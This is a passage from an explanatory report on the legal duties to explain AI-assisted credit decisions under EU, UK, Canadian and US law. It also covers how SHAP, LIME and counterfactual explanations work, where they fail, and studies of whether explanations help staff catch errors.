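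The statement that firms need not guarantee any specific level of AI literacy applies only to Article 4. A bank could not rely on it to justify having an incompetent person oversee its credit scoring system, because Article 26(2) separately requires overseers to have the necessary competence. The 2026 regulation did not change that wording.

National authorities and the Commission's AI Office began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). That was six days after the softer version of Article 4 took effect. Breaches of Article 4 are not on the Act's general list of offences that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, so for most deployers the penalty depends on national law. No enforcement of Article 4 is publicly known so far. The AI Office sent its first formal requests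 for information on 29 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that they went to providers of general-purpose AI models and covered matters such as safety and copyright, not staff training.

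## What must staff be able to tell the person affected?

Data protection law in the EU and the UK, Article 86 of the AI Act, credit law in the United States and a directive for government departments in Canada require organisations to give reasons to the people affected. These rules bind the organisation rather than the officer. A bank could therefore use a standard letter that the officer doesn't draft, but the letter must still be accurate about the individual applicant, and the officer is probably the person the applicant will phone about it.

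### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them and is based solely on automated processing. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still contest the decision, give their point of view and ask for a human to intervene.

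The EU Court of Justice's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) makes it doubtful that a bank can avoid Article 22 by having an officer click "refuse". A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA about it, the agency told her the score and outlined its method. It refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

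The Court disagreed with SCHUFA. It held that "decision" is broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. Where a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is itself an automated decision. The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation, and the lender could not give her one because it generally lacks the information.

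The judgment concerned an agency that calculates scores for others, so it does not directly settle what applies to a bank that runs its own scoring system. But the same reasoning would make it hard for the bank to rely on an officer who follows the score almost every time. The bank needs to know how often its officers depart from the score, and the officer must be able to say truthfully whether he considered anything else. He must also know who can reconsider a refusal, because the applicant may ask for that.

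### Why a formula is not an explanation

Someone subject to such a decision can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) explains what this means. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. The firm told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and gave her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

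The Austrian court dealing with her case appointed an expert, who wanted the firm to disclose a lot more, including her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The firm would also have to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

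The Court of Justice held instead that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough. The right exists so that people can understand a decision before they contest it, and the firm cannot refuse to explain on the grounds that its system is complicated.

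The explanation must let her understand which of her personal data the system used. The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, like the bank's $14,000 figure, and can mislead in the same way. The Court left the Austrian judges to decide whether such an explanation would be enough in the case before them.

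The words "actually applied" matter because the firm's account did not fit the refusal. The Court held that if the real assessment differed from the one the firm had described to the customer, the firm had to explain the difference. A loan officer therefore can't rely on a general leaflet about credit scoring. He needs to know which score the bank used for this applicant, which of her data went into it and, in outline, how they led to a refusal. The applicant has a separate right to see her data and check that they are correct, so the officer should also know where the $4,000 figure came from.

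The European Commission proposed a bill to change these rules in November 2025. It would reword Article 22 as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed, and clarify that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. It would also make it easier to refuse access requests that abuse the right. The AI regulation of July 2026 is separate and did not make these changes, so the existing text applies unless the EU adopts the bill.

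### Trade secrets

SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet both relied on trade secrets to withhold information, and a bank's supplier may do the same. Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a business secret, but the Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A firm that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or someone else's personal data, must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

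This protects some secrets, depending on the case, but it also means the bank cannot give "the model is confidential" as its final answer. The conflict should arise less often than suppliers fear, because a useful explanation rarely needs the formula. An officer can say that the account balance counted most without revealing how many points it was worth.

He does need to know where the limit is. If the applicant asks for the exact weights, he should pass the request to the bank's data protection staff rather than refuse it himself or guess. The bank must be able to get the information from its supplier, or it will have nothing to give the authority.

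### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The GDPR's right to an explanation is clearest when no person has had a real part in the decision. If the loan officer reads the file, weighs the savings and then refuses, the decision is probably not solely automated, and the applicant's claim under Article 15(1)(h) is much weaker. Article 86 of the AI Act fills part of this gap by covering decisions that a deployer takes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes the final choice. Günther and colleagues cite Article 86 as the source of their loan applicant's right to an explanation.

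If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's part in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. To answer, the officer must be able to describe his own part as well as the system's: whether he could depart from the score, what else he looked at, and why he still refused.

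Article 86 applies to the uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure, but not to products that are high-risk only under Annex I. EU or national law can make further exceptions. The right to an explanation applies only where EU law does not already provide it elsewhere, so an applicant who can get the same explanation under the GDPR would use the GDPR instead.

It is unclear whether Article 86 already applies. The 2026 regulation postponed the duties in the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in the chapter on remedies, and the Act's general start date was 2 August 2026. On that reading, the applicant can already use Article 86. A bank could reply that the right concerns only high-risk systems, and that the rules classifying systems as high-risk are in the postponed chapter. It could add that the Act's exemption for systems already on the market should cover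 this duty too.

The wording can be read either way, and a court will have to decide. Until then, a bank would be wise to answer requests as if the right applied, because it may have to provide much of the same information under the GDPR anyway.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

In February 2026, new rules under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. They give organisations more freedom to make significant decisions automatically, unless the decisions use especially sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

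The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires organisations to consider how far they reached the decision by profiling. Ministers can add detail through regulations. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, has addressed what counts as meaningful in its guidance on AI, which it wrote for the old Article 22. Under that guidance, reviewers should play an active rather than a token role. They should interpret and weigh the system's recommendation, consider other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. The regulator has also planned guidance on the 2025 Act.

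This makes the officer's ability to interpret the score part of the legal test. If he doesn't know what 78 means, he cannot weigh it against the applicant's other savings, and his signature is weak evidence that a human took part in the decision. The same is true if he understands the score but approves whatever the screen recommends. In either case, the bank may owe the applicant safeguards that it thought were unnecessary because a person had signed the form. The bank would have stronger evidence of his involvement if it recorded what he considered as well as his approval.

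### Canada's link between explanation and training

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making connects the duty to explain with staff training more directly than the European rules do. The Treasury Board issued it for federal departments, so it covers a caseworker checking benefit claims but not a loan officer at a private bank. Departments must train employees well enough to review, explain and oversee an automated system's operations. The training required depends on how seriously the system's decisions affect people.

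| Level | Likely effect of the decision | Explanation | Employee training |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, and brief | General description of common results | No specific requirement |
| II | Moderate and short-term | Individual explanation of a refusal | Documentation on the system's design and functions |
| III | High and hard to reverse | Individual explanation of a refusal | Documentation and completed training courses |
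| IV | Very high and irreversible | Individual explanation of a refusal | Documentation, recurring courses and a way to verify completion |

The table shows the scheme before the Treasury Board amended the Directive in June 2025, so some details may have changed. *SCITUS* (Etemad, 2026), a consultant's preprint on Canadian AI rules, still describes four levels and gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for departments to bring older systems into line with the amended version.

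An individual explanation has to cover the system's role, the data, the criteria applied to that data, and the output, along with whatever the person needs to interpret the output. It must also justify the decision by giving the main factors behind it. The caseworker has to know roughly the same things. In the Dutch childcare case, reviewers knew what the parent had entered but not which indicators had produced the score, so they could not have given such an explanation even if they knew the benefit rules well.

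The training requirements fall short of their aim. At level II, documentation may be enough, although a caseworker can receive a manual without understanding it. Even at level IV, the department only has to verify that employees have completed the training, not that they can explain a refusal.

### Adverse action notices in the United States

US lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used machine learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to send an adverse action notice. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, a lender that evaluates and denies an application has 30 days to send the notice. It must either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant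 she has the right to request them.

Regulation B requires creditors to give applicants the principal reasons for denying credit. Telling applicants that they failed to achieve a qualifying score is not enough. The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", as quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023). The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets no fixed number of reasons in its official interpretation, but considers more than four unlikely to help.

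The interpretation also describes ways to select the main reasons, such as comparing the applicant with people whose total score only just passed. Suppose that, in a simple points system, those people average 20 points for account balance and 28 for income. If she scores 12 and 26, she is eight points behind on balance and two behind on income, so the lender would list balance first. The lender could instead compare her with all applicants, which may produce a different order. The officer doesn't need to do this calculation, but he should know that the main reason depends on which comparison someone else chose.

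The lender does not have to tell the applicant how or why a factor counted against her. The notice may list "length of residence", for example, without adding that the period was too short. This is much less than the explanation of procedure and principles required in the EU, and it leaves the applicant to work out what to change.

The CFPB issued two circulars on how these rules apply to AI. The first, from 2022, said that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific reasons. It also warned that a post hoc explanation only approximates a model, so the lender must be able to check the explanation's accuracy. The second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), said that a lender could not tick the closest item on the bureau's sample checklist of common reasons if it did not reflect the real reason. The CFPB gave "purchasing history" as an example of a reason too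 general to explain which behaviour had led a lender to reduce someone's credit.

Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, when the bureau withdrew many of its guidance documents. The National Consumer Law Center, a US consumer organisation, counts 67 and points out that the bureau did not question their content in its notice and left open the possibility of reinstating some. In *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, a column in a mortgage trade magazine, Liput (2026) reports that a "Circular 2026-03" restated the duty in May 2026. This is unconfirmed, and the number may be a mistake for 2022-03.

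Withdrawing the circular did not remove the duty to give specific and accurate reasons, because that duty comes from the regulation. The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, but National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* does not list adverse action notices among the core changes. Lenders no longer have the bureau's view of how specific a reason has to be when a model uses unfamiliar data.

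### Two letters to the refused applicant

Suppose that the system considers the applicant's age, income and account balance, and that the bank sends her this letter:

> Our automated system gave your application a score of 78, which is below our minimum of 85. We therefore cannot offer you a loan. The system belongs to our supplier and its workings are confidential.

Everything in it may be true, but she learns neither what counted against her nor what she can do about it. An adequate letter would be longer:

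> We have decided not to offer you a loan. The main reason is the $4,000 balance of your current account with us. Your yearly income of $50,000 also counted against you, but less. We used an automated system that considers your age, your income and this balance. It estimated a 78 per cent chance that you would repay in full, and we normally lend at 85 per cent or more. With a balance of $14,000 and the same age and income, the estimate would have been 85 per cent. We can't promise the same result for a later application, because a change in your age or income could also affect it. The system does not count savings at other banks. You told us you have some, but we have not seen a statement. If you send us one, a loan officer who can change the decision will look at your application again. You can also tell us if you think the decision is wrong for another reason.

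| Rule | First letter | Second letter |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B: specific principal reasons | Fails, because a score below the minimum is not a reason | Passes, if these were the main factors behind the refusal |
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h): how the bank used her data | Fails, because it names none of the data | Probably passes |
| GDPR Article 22(3): human intervention and a way to contest | Offers neither | Passes, if the officer really can change the decision |
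| AI Act Article 86: the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Gives the role but not the main elements | Probably passes |

The GDPR rows apply if the refusal was solely automated, and the last row applies once Article 86 is in effect. The bank would also have to give a US applicant the standard notice about discrimination and the address of the agency that supervises the bank. A notice giving only "account balance" and "income" as reasons might satisfy the US rule on reasons if those descriptions were specific enough, but it would fall short in the EU, where the applicant could ask how the system had used that information.

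The officer can find the score and the two reasons on his screen, but to write most of the rest of the second letter he has to know what the score, the balance and the $14,000 figure mean. The bank also has to have given someone the power to reopen the case, or the offer in the last paragraph is false.

His own reasoning may belong in the letter too. If he saw a statement and refused because the savings were in her mother's name, the account balance would no longer be the whole reason. Regulation B requires the lender to give the reasons it actually acted on, including a judgement by its staff. If only the statement is missing, he might do better to ask for it before refusing. Consumer Compliance Outlook describes a procedure in which the lender notifies the applicant that the application is incomplete and sets a deadline for the missing information.

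## What can a non-specialist conclude from an explanation tool?

To explain the refusal to the applicant, the loan officer needs to know which inputs counted most and what balance would have got her the loan. If the bank's model is too complex to follow, this usually comes from a post hoc method. SHAP or LIME produces the bars on his screen, and a counterfactual explanation produces the $14,000 figure. People can easily mistake what each method calculates for something more useful.

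| Method | Question it answers | Question users often think it answers |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | How can we divide the gap between this score and a baseline among the inputs? | How much would the score change if this input changed? |
| LIME | Which simple formula best imitates the model on made-up cases close to this one? | What rule did the model apply to this person? |
| Counterfactual explanation | Which similar set of data would have got a different decision? | What must this person do to get a different decision? |

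### SHAP

SHAP uses an idea from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the inputs as the players and the model's output as the winnings. The method starts from a baseline, usually the average output, and works out how far each input moves the score away from it. An input's effect can depend on which other inputs the model already has, so SHAP considers every order in which one could add them and takes the average:

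> φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

φⱼ is the share of the score attributed to input j, and d is the number of inputs. S is a group of inputs that leaves out j, and the sum covers every such group. v(S) is the score when the model has the person's own values for the inputs in S and baseline values for the rest. The second bracket is what j adds to the score when it joins the group. The first bracket is the proportion of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly that group comes before j.

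Suppose a system scores loan applicants using only income and account balance, each rated good or poor. The baseline is an applicant with poor ratings on both, who scores 55. A good income alone adds 10 points, a good balance alone adds nothing, and both together add 30. An applicant with both scores 85 and just qualifies for a loan. The two inputs can be added in two orders, and each order counts for half.

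| Order | Income adds | Balance adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then balance | 10 − 0 = 10 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| Balance, then income | 30 − 0 = 30 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 20 | 10 |

The two values add up to the full 30 points, as SHAP values always do. The 10 points for balance are the average of 0, the gain for an applicant with a poor income, and 20, the gain for one with a good income. But a loan officer who sees "balance: 10" may conclude that a good balance adds 10 points to anyone's score. He might advise an applicant with a poor income and a poor balance to save, expecting her score to rise from 55 to 65, when it would stay at 55. He might tell an applicant with a good income and a poor balance, who scores 65, that saving isn't worth the trouble because it would only get her to 75, when it would take her to 85 and get her the loan.

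The chart for the applicant who scores 65 could mislead him too. Her income gets 10 points and her balance gets 0, because her balance is just as poor as the baseline's. Yet her balance is the only thing keeping her from getting the loan. If the provider had used a successful applicant with a score of 85 as the baseline, her income would get 0 and her balance minus 20. Both charts are correct, but the choice of baseline matters in the same way as the choice of comparison group in a US adverse action notice. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that they all rely on assumptions, and propose a checklist for reporting those assumptions.

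For some models, SHAP values do show the effect of changing an input. Suppose every extra $1,000 in an account adds 2 points to the score, whatever the other inputs are, and the average balance is $9,000. An applicant with $4,000 then gets a SHAP value of minus 10 for balance, and saving another $5,000 would raise her score by 10 points. Günther and colleagues explain in their 2026 paper that this reading is correct when a model is additive, meaning that its score is a sum of separate terms, one for each input. They consider it unrealistic to expect models to be additive in practice.

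Researchers used a model that predicts heart disease to show how wrong a simple reading of a SHAP chart can be. On a chart of one patient and the 50 most similar patients, the SHAP value for age rose with age, so a doctor would probably conclude that the model would give this patient a higher risk if he were older. When the researchers raised his age and left his other data unchanged, the predicted risk fell. The SHAP values of other inputs can also change with age, and a chart for age alone does not show this.

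SHAP also describes the model rather than the world. Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution methods do not measure causes unless further assumptions hold, and that researchers rarely state those assumptions. A long bar for account balance in a SHAP chart does not show that saving money makes people more likely to repay.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME as a way to explain the predictions of any classifier, which is a model that sorts cases into categories. It also works with scores. For the loan applicant, the software makes many altered copies of her data, with a slightly higher income or a lower balance, for example, and runs the bank's model on each. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies most like her. The formula is usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, and the weights become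 the bars on the officer's screen. In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

> L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the bank's model and L measures how badly g imitates it on the copies. π gives the closer copies more weight, and Ω is a penalty for making g complicated.

Someone has to decide how close the copies must be to the applicant, and LIME can miss a jump in the score whether the range is narrow or wide. Suppose the applicant would score 78 with a balance below $14,000 and 85 with a balance of $14,000 or more. If the copies have balances between $3,000 and $5,000, they all score 78, so LIME gives balance a weight of zero. If the balances are spread evenly from zero to $20,000 and LIME weights them equally, the best-fitting straight line rises by about 0.44 points per $1,000. An officer relying on that line would tell her that she needs almost $16,000 more to gain the missing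 7 points, when $10,000 would be enough.

The software usually chooses the copies at random, so running it again can produce different bars. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. A provider can make the software reuse the same random numbers, which gives the officer the same bars every time but doesn't make them more accurate.

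LIME and SHAP can also disagree about the same decision. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows that eight popular methods, including LIME and a common version of SHAP, all approximate the model near a single case. They differ only in which cases count as near and how they measure the error. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that two methods ranked the inputs in the same order of importance, and a correlation of 0 would mean that their rankings were unrelated. A bank that used two methods might therefore find two different main reasons for the same refusal, even if both tools worked correctly.

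### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed counterfactual explanations to help people understand decisions, contest them and get a different result in future. The software searches for data similar to the person's that would lead to a different decision, then reports the difference. Its designers have to choose which inputs it may change and how to compare the size of those changes. They might have to decide, for instance, whether earning $1,000 more is a bigger change than saving another $10,000.

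The applicant plans to have the suggested $14,000 by the age of 34, and Günther and colleagues name the assumptions behind such a plan. Monotonicity here means that saving or earning more than the suggested amount would not hurt her. Stability of the counterfactual means that it will still work if other details change, such as her age. She may also assume stability around the input, meaning that people with similar data would be refused too and would need roughly the same change. A complex model could break all three, as in this invented example:

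| Age | Income | Balance | Decision | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | $50,000 | $4,000 | Refuse | Her application |
| 32 | $50,000 | $14,000 | Approve | The counterfactual is correct |
| 32 | $50,000 | $16,000 | Refuse | Monotonicity fails |
| 34 | $50,000 | $14,000 | Refuse | The counterfactual is not stable |
| 32 | $51,000 | $4,000 | Approve | There is no stability around the input |

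A random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, can produce patterns like this. For example, the bank's records might contain only a few people of her age with about $16,000, several of whom failed to repay. The trees could then learn to refuse people in that narrow range, even though the extra $2,000 did not cause the defaults.

In the last row, a pay rise of $1,000 would have been enough to change the decision for her. The software can miss this because practical tools look for a similar case with a different decision, without proving that it is the closest one. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call such a case a weak counterfactual. A strong counterfactual is the closest such case, so anyone whose data were closer to the applicant's would also be refused.

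Real data can produce similar failures. For their 2026 paper, Günther and colleagues trained a random forest of 20 trees on Californian census data to predict whether someone had a high income. In one case, the counterfactual involved working longer hours, but increasing the hours further made the prediction unfavourable again. A single decision tree trained on the same data behaved as users would expect. The researchers accept that a bank might be unlikely to use such an irregular model, but they argue that the applicant cannot tell from the explanation whether the bank uses one, and the loan officer usually can't either.

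### Why the model has to be simple

Better software could fix some of these problems, such as the missed pay rise. But Günther and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that explanations of single decisions have a limit that better software cannot remove. They conjecture that a model with useful explanations of this kind for every case must already be simple, and they prove a version of this.

Their proof depends on a definition of an informative explanation. Imagine every model the bank might be using, and keep only those that would give the applicant a score of 78. Then look at the explanation and discard every model that would have produced a different one. The explanation is informative if the remaining models are less complex as a group than they were before this step:

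> R(same score and same explanation) < R(same score)

R stands for Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the models in a group can match labels assigned at random. If the group can match random labels just as well after the explanation as before, the explanation has not narrowed down how the bank's model behaves in general, though it may have ruled out a few models.

Under this definition, SHAP values are not informative if the officer knows only that the model is a decision tree of unlimited depth. Such a tree can divide applicants into very small groups and score each group separately. The applicant's SHAP values depend on the model's average score and its scores for people who share at least one exact value with her, such as the same income. A deep tree can produce the same SHAP values for her and still score other people in almost any way. If the officer knows that the tree has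 only a few levels, the same SHAP values become informative.

The pattern is similar for the other methods. Weak counterfactuals are informative for shallow trees but not for trees of unlimited depth. LIME approximates the slope of the score around the applicant's data, which is informative only if the model's slopes are limited and change gradually. Even an additive model can be too complex for SHAP to be informative. SHAP could correctly give minus 10 for a balance of $4,000, but if the balance term jumps up and down with every dollar, a reader can't infer anything from this about a balance of $4,100.

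One objection is that an explanation only has to account for one decision, so it doesn't matter whether it reveals how the model treats anyone else. Günther and colleagues reply that the methods calculate explanations from the model's behaviour on other data, and that nobody can judge a method from a single explanation. Their reply is persuasive when the officer gives advice, because the applicant will come back with different data. It is less persuasive when he only has to report what counted against her this time, as in a US adverse action notice, because the theorem does not show that the reported reason is false.

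The result also shows only whether an explanation is informative, not how much it reveals. The researchers acknowledge that they don't yet know how simple a model must be for explanations to be useful in practice. A bank's model is not an arbitrary tree, since its developers will have tested it and probably limited its depth. But this helps the officer only if someone tells him those limits.

Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current post hoc methods could be appropriate for high-risk uses under the AI Act. That conclusion goes further than their mathematics, because Article 86 requires the main elements of one decision. A bank might be able to give those without enabling the applicant to predict other decisions. Their proposed remedy applies more widely. The provider could disclose that the model is simple in some specific way, or show that the explanation changes little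 across a stated range of similar data.

### Limits that remain when the explanation looks reasonable

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues at the FSI list five limitations of explanation methods. One is that explanations may not hold for a wider group of people. Another is inaccuracy, meaning that the explanation does not reflect how the model reached its decision, as when LIME fits a straight line through a sudden jump. SHAP can be inaccurate in a less visible way. To leave out an input, its most common version fills in values from other people, whether or not they fit the rest of the applicant's data, so it may run the model on a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Günther and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical example in which changing the model only for combinations of inputs that never occur alters the SHAP values but leaves everyone's score the same.

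Explanations can also be unstable, meaning that a small change in the data can alter them greatly. In the heart disease study, SHAP values for a random forest's predictions showed age having opposite effects for patients of almost the same age. If this happened with a credit model, an officer might tell one applicant that her age had counted against her and tell a similar applicant that it had helped.

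These problems are harder to find because there is no ground truth to check an explanation against. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that there is no universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete. A bank can check a prediction by waiting to see whether a borrower repays, but no later event will confirm that balance was the main reason for a score.

This also gives the bank some freedom to choose a convenient explanation. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that these methods are unsuitable when the organisation giving the explanation and the person receiving it have conflicting interests. A bank that wants to play down the role of age could try several methods and baselines and report the one that gives age the shortest bar. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee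 and von Luxburg, 2024) studies whether outsiders could check explanations by collecting many of them, along with the decisions, and looking for inconsistencies. An applicant has only her own decision and explanation, so she cannot do this alone.

The remaining limitation is that misleading explanations can seem plausible. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues repeat an example from insurance supervisors in which a customer is told, based on SHAP, that her driving history had a "40% impact" on her premium. She might think that a perfect record would cut it by 40 per cent. But SHAP divides up the difference between her premium and a baseline. If the baseline is the average premium of €500, hers is €600 and every factor raised it, 40 per cent means €40. A better record would not necessarily save her that amount either, for the same reason that a good balance was not worth 10 points.

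A loan officer is unlikely to spot this kind of error by judgement alone. "Account balance too low" sounds like a sensible reason for refusing a loan, even when the calculation behind it is wrong. The next section covers experiments with users that show how often people accept such explanations when the system is wrong.

### What are these tools still good for?

Ribeiro and colleagues intended LIME partly for finding out why a classifier should not be trusted, and the case for such tools is strongest for this use. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a random forest of 500 trees that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, with 92.4 per cent accuracy on test data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on a quirk of the dataset and so would have failed on ordinary documents, which the accuracy figure did not reveal.

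Explanations of a model as complex as a forest of 500 decision trees come with no guarantee. Günther and colleagues say that their 2025 result also applies to developers checking their own models. But a developer can treat an explanation as a hypothesis to test. If a LIME explanation indicates that the model depends on certain words, she can remove them and see whether the predictions change. A wrong explanation wastes some of her time, but if a loan officer passes one on, an applicant may save for two years to no purpose.

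If the system lets the officer change an input and recalculate the score, he can test the effect of a change himself. In the example with good and poor incomes, he would enter a good balance for the applicant with a poor income and see that her score stayed at 55. This shows whether a change would affect her score, which people often mistakenly use SHAP to find out. The result is also easier to understand than a SHAP value because it involves no baseline or averaging. The test assumes that everything else about her stays the same and that the bank does not change its model before she returns.

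The provider or the bank's validator would have to do more testing to support broader statements. For SHAP, Günther and colleagues (2026) suggest taking the 50 most similar people, varying one input for each, and measuring how far the changes in the prediction differ from the chart. If they differ a lot, the chart does not show what changing that input would do. For counterfactuals, the provider can look for the range of data over which the advice holds. In a decision tree trained on German credit data, the advice to save 100 marks also held for any larger amount, provided the applicant did not open a current account. Günther and colleagues propose giving users these findings in plain language on an "explanation card".

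What the officer can tell the applicant therefore depends on what someone has tested:

| What he wants to say | What he needs |
|---|---|
| "With $14,000 and nothing else different, we would have approved the loan." | One new calculation with that balance |
| "Your balance counted against you more than your income did." | SHAP values with a stated baseline, and new calculations that change each input to its baseline value and point the same way |
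| "Save at least $14,000 and apply again in two years." | Tests covering higher balances, her likely income and her age by then, and a bank that will still be using the same model and threshold |
| "Anyone in a similar position needs about $10,000 more." | Tests covering applicants with similar data |

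## Do explanations help staff catch wrong decisions?

Explanations often make people feel that they understand a system, but in most experiments they have not made people better at noticing when it is wrong. In some experiments they have made people worse at it. Researchers measure success in three ways that are easy to confuse:

| Outcome | How researchers measure it | In the loan officer's case |
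|---|---|---|
| Feeling of understanding | Ask users how clear or helpful they find the explanation | He says that the bars make the score clear |
| Ability to predict the system | Ask users to guess the output before they see it | He guesses that the next applicant will score about 70, and she does |
| Overriding errors | Show users some wrong outputs and see whether they depart from them | He approves a good applicant whose savings elsewhere the system has missed |

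Only the last outcome protects the applicant from a wrong refusal, but the first is the easiest to measure. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of research on explanations for doctors, describes a study of 118 people in which counterfactual explanations beat two other methods, including LIME, on understanding, trust and satisfaction. A provider could quote such a result in its sales material, but the bank could not learn from it whether officers will go against a bad score.

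### Seeing inside a simple model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, looked at all three outcomes. In four experiments, they asked 3,800 people recruited online to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. The researchers varied whether the model used two of those facts or all eight, and whether participants could see its formula. The two-fact model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

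In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, those who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. They also reported slightly more confidence in the model than people who saw the eight-fact model without its formula, but this difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower apartment prices. On ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than the others, even though everyone would have made better estimates by accepting its predictions.

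To see whether people would catch a serious error, the researchers included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added the full amount for every bathroom. The formula showed the cause of the error, but participants who could see it stayed closer to the model's prediction than participants who could not. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who had no model made better estimates than people who had one.

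Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. A loan officer could likewise overlook something strange in an applicant's file while working out how her inputs add up to 78. But he would have more at stake than the participants, who received a flat $2.50, and would know more about loans than most of them knew about New York apartments.

### Specialists misread the tools too

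Training in machine learning doesn't prevent these mistakes. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted people's incomes, using either SHAP or the charts of an additive model. The researchers had built six common problems into the model. For example, they had changed the recorded age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in the chart at that age. Only four of the 11 noticed anything suspicious about the spike. One of the other seven said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

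All of the data scientists had received a printed tutorial. On average, they found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with the labels rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These people had less confidence in the model, but they were just as confident as the others that the explanations were reasonable. About two-thirds of all respondents leaned towards putting the model into use.

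A later experiment suggests that such tools can also discourage people from checking for themselves. In *Interpretability Gone Bad* (2024), Kaur, Conrad and colleagues studied 119 machine learning practitioners, only some of whom had interpretability tools. Those with the tools spent a fifth as much time on the task as those without, and were 17 per cent less accurate about the data and the model. The researchers attribute this to bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough.

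Experience may help a little. In the 2020 survey, more experienced data scientists were less inclined to accept a model with nonsensical explanations. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) interviewed and observed 23 data scientists for *From Curiosity to Caution* and found that experts used the tools efficiently and cautiously, while novices were driven by curiosity. Neither study shows that experience makes people good at catching errors. The tasks in both studies are also closer to a validator's job than a loan officer's, because they involve looking for faults in a whole model. Still, if specialists misread SHAP charts after a tutorial, a bank should not assume that its officers will read them correctly after a similar one.

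### Explanations can persuade people to accept errors

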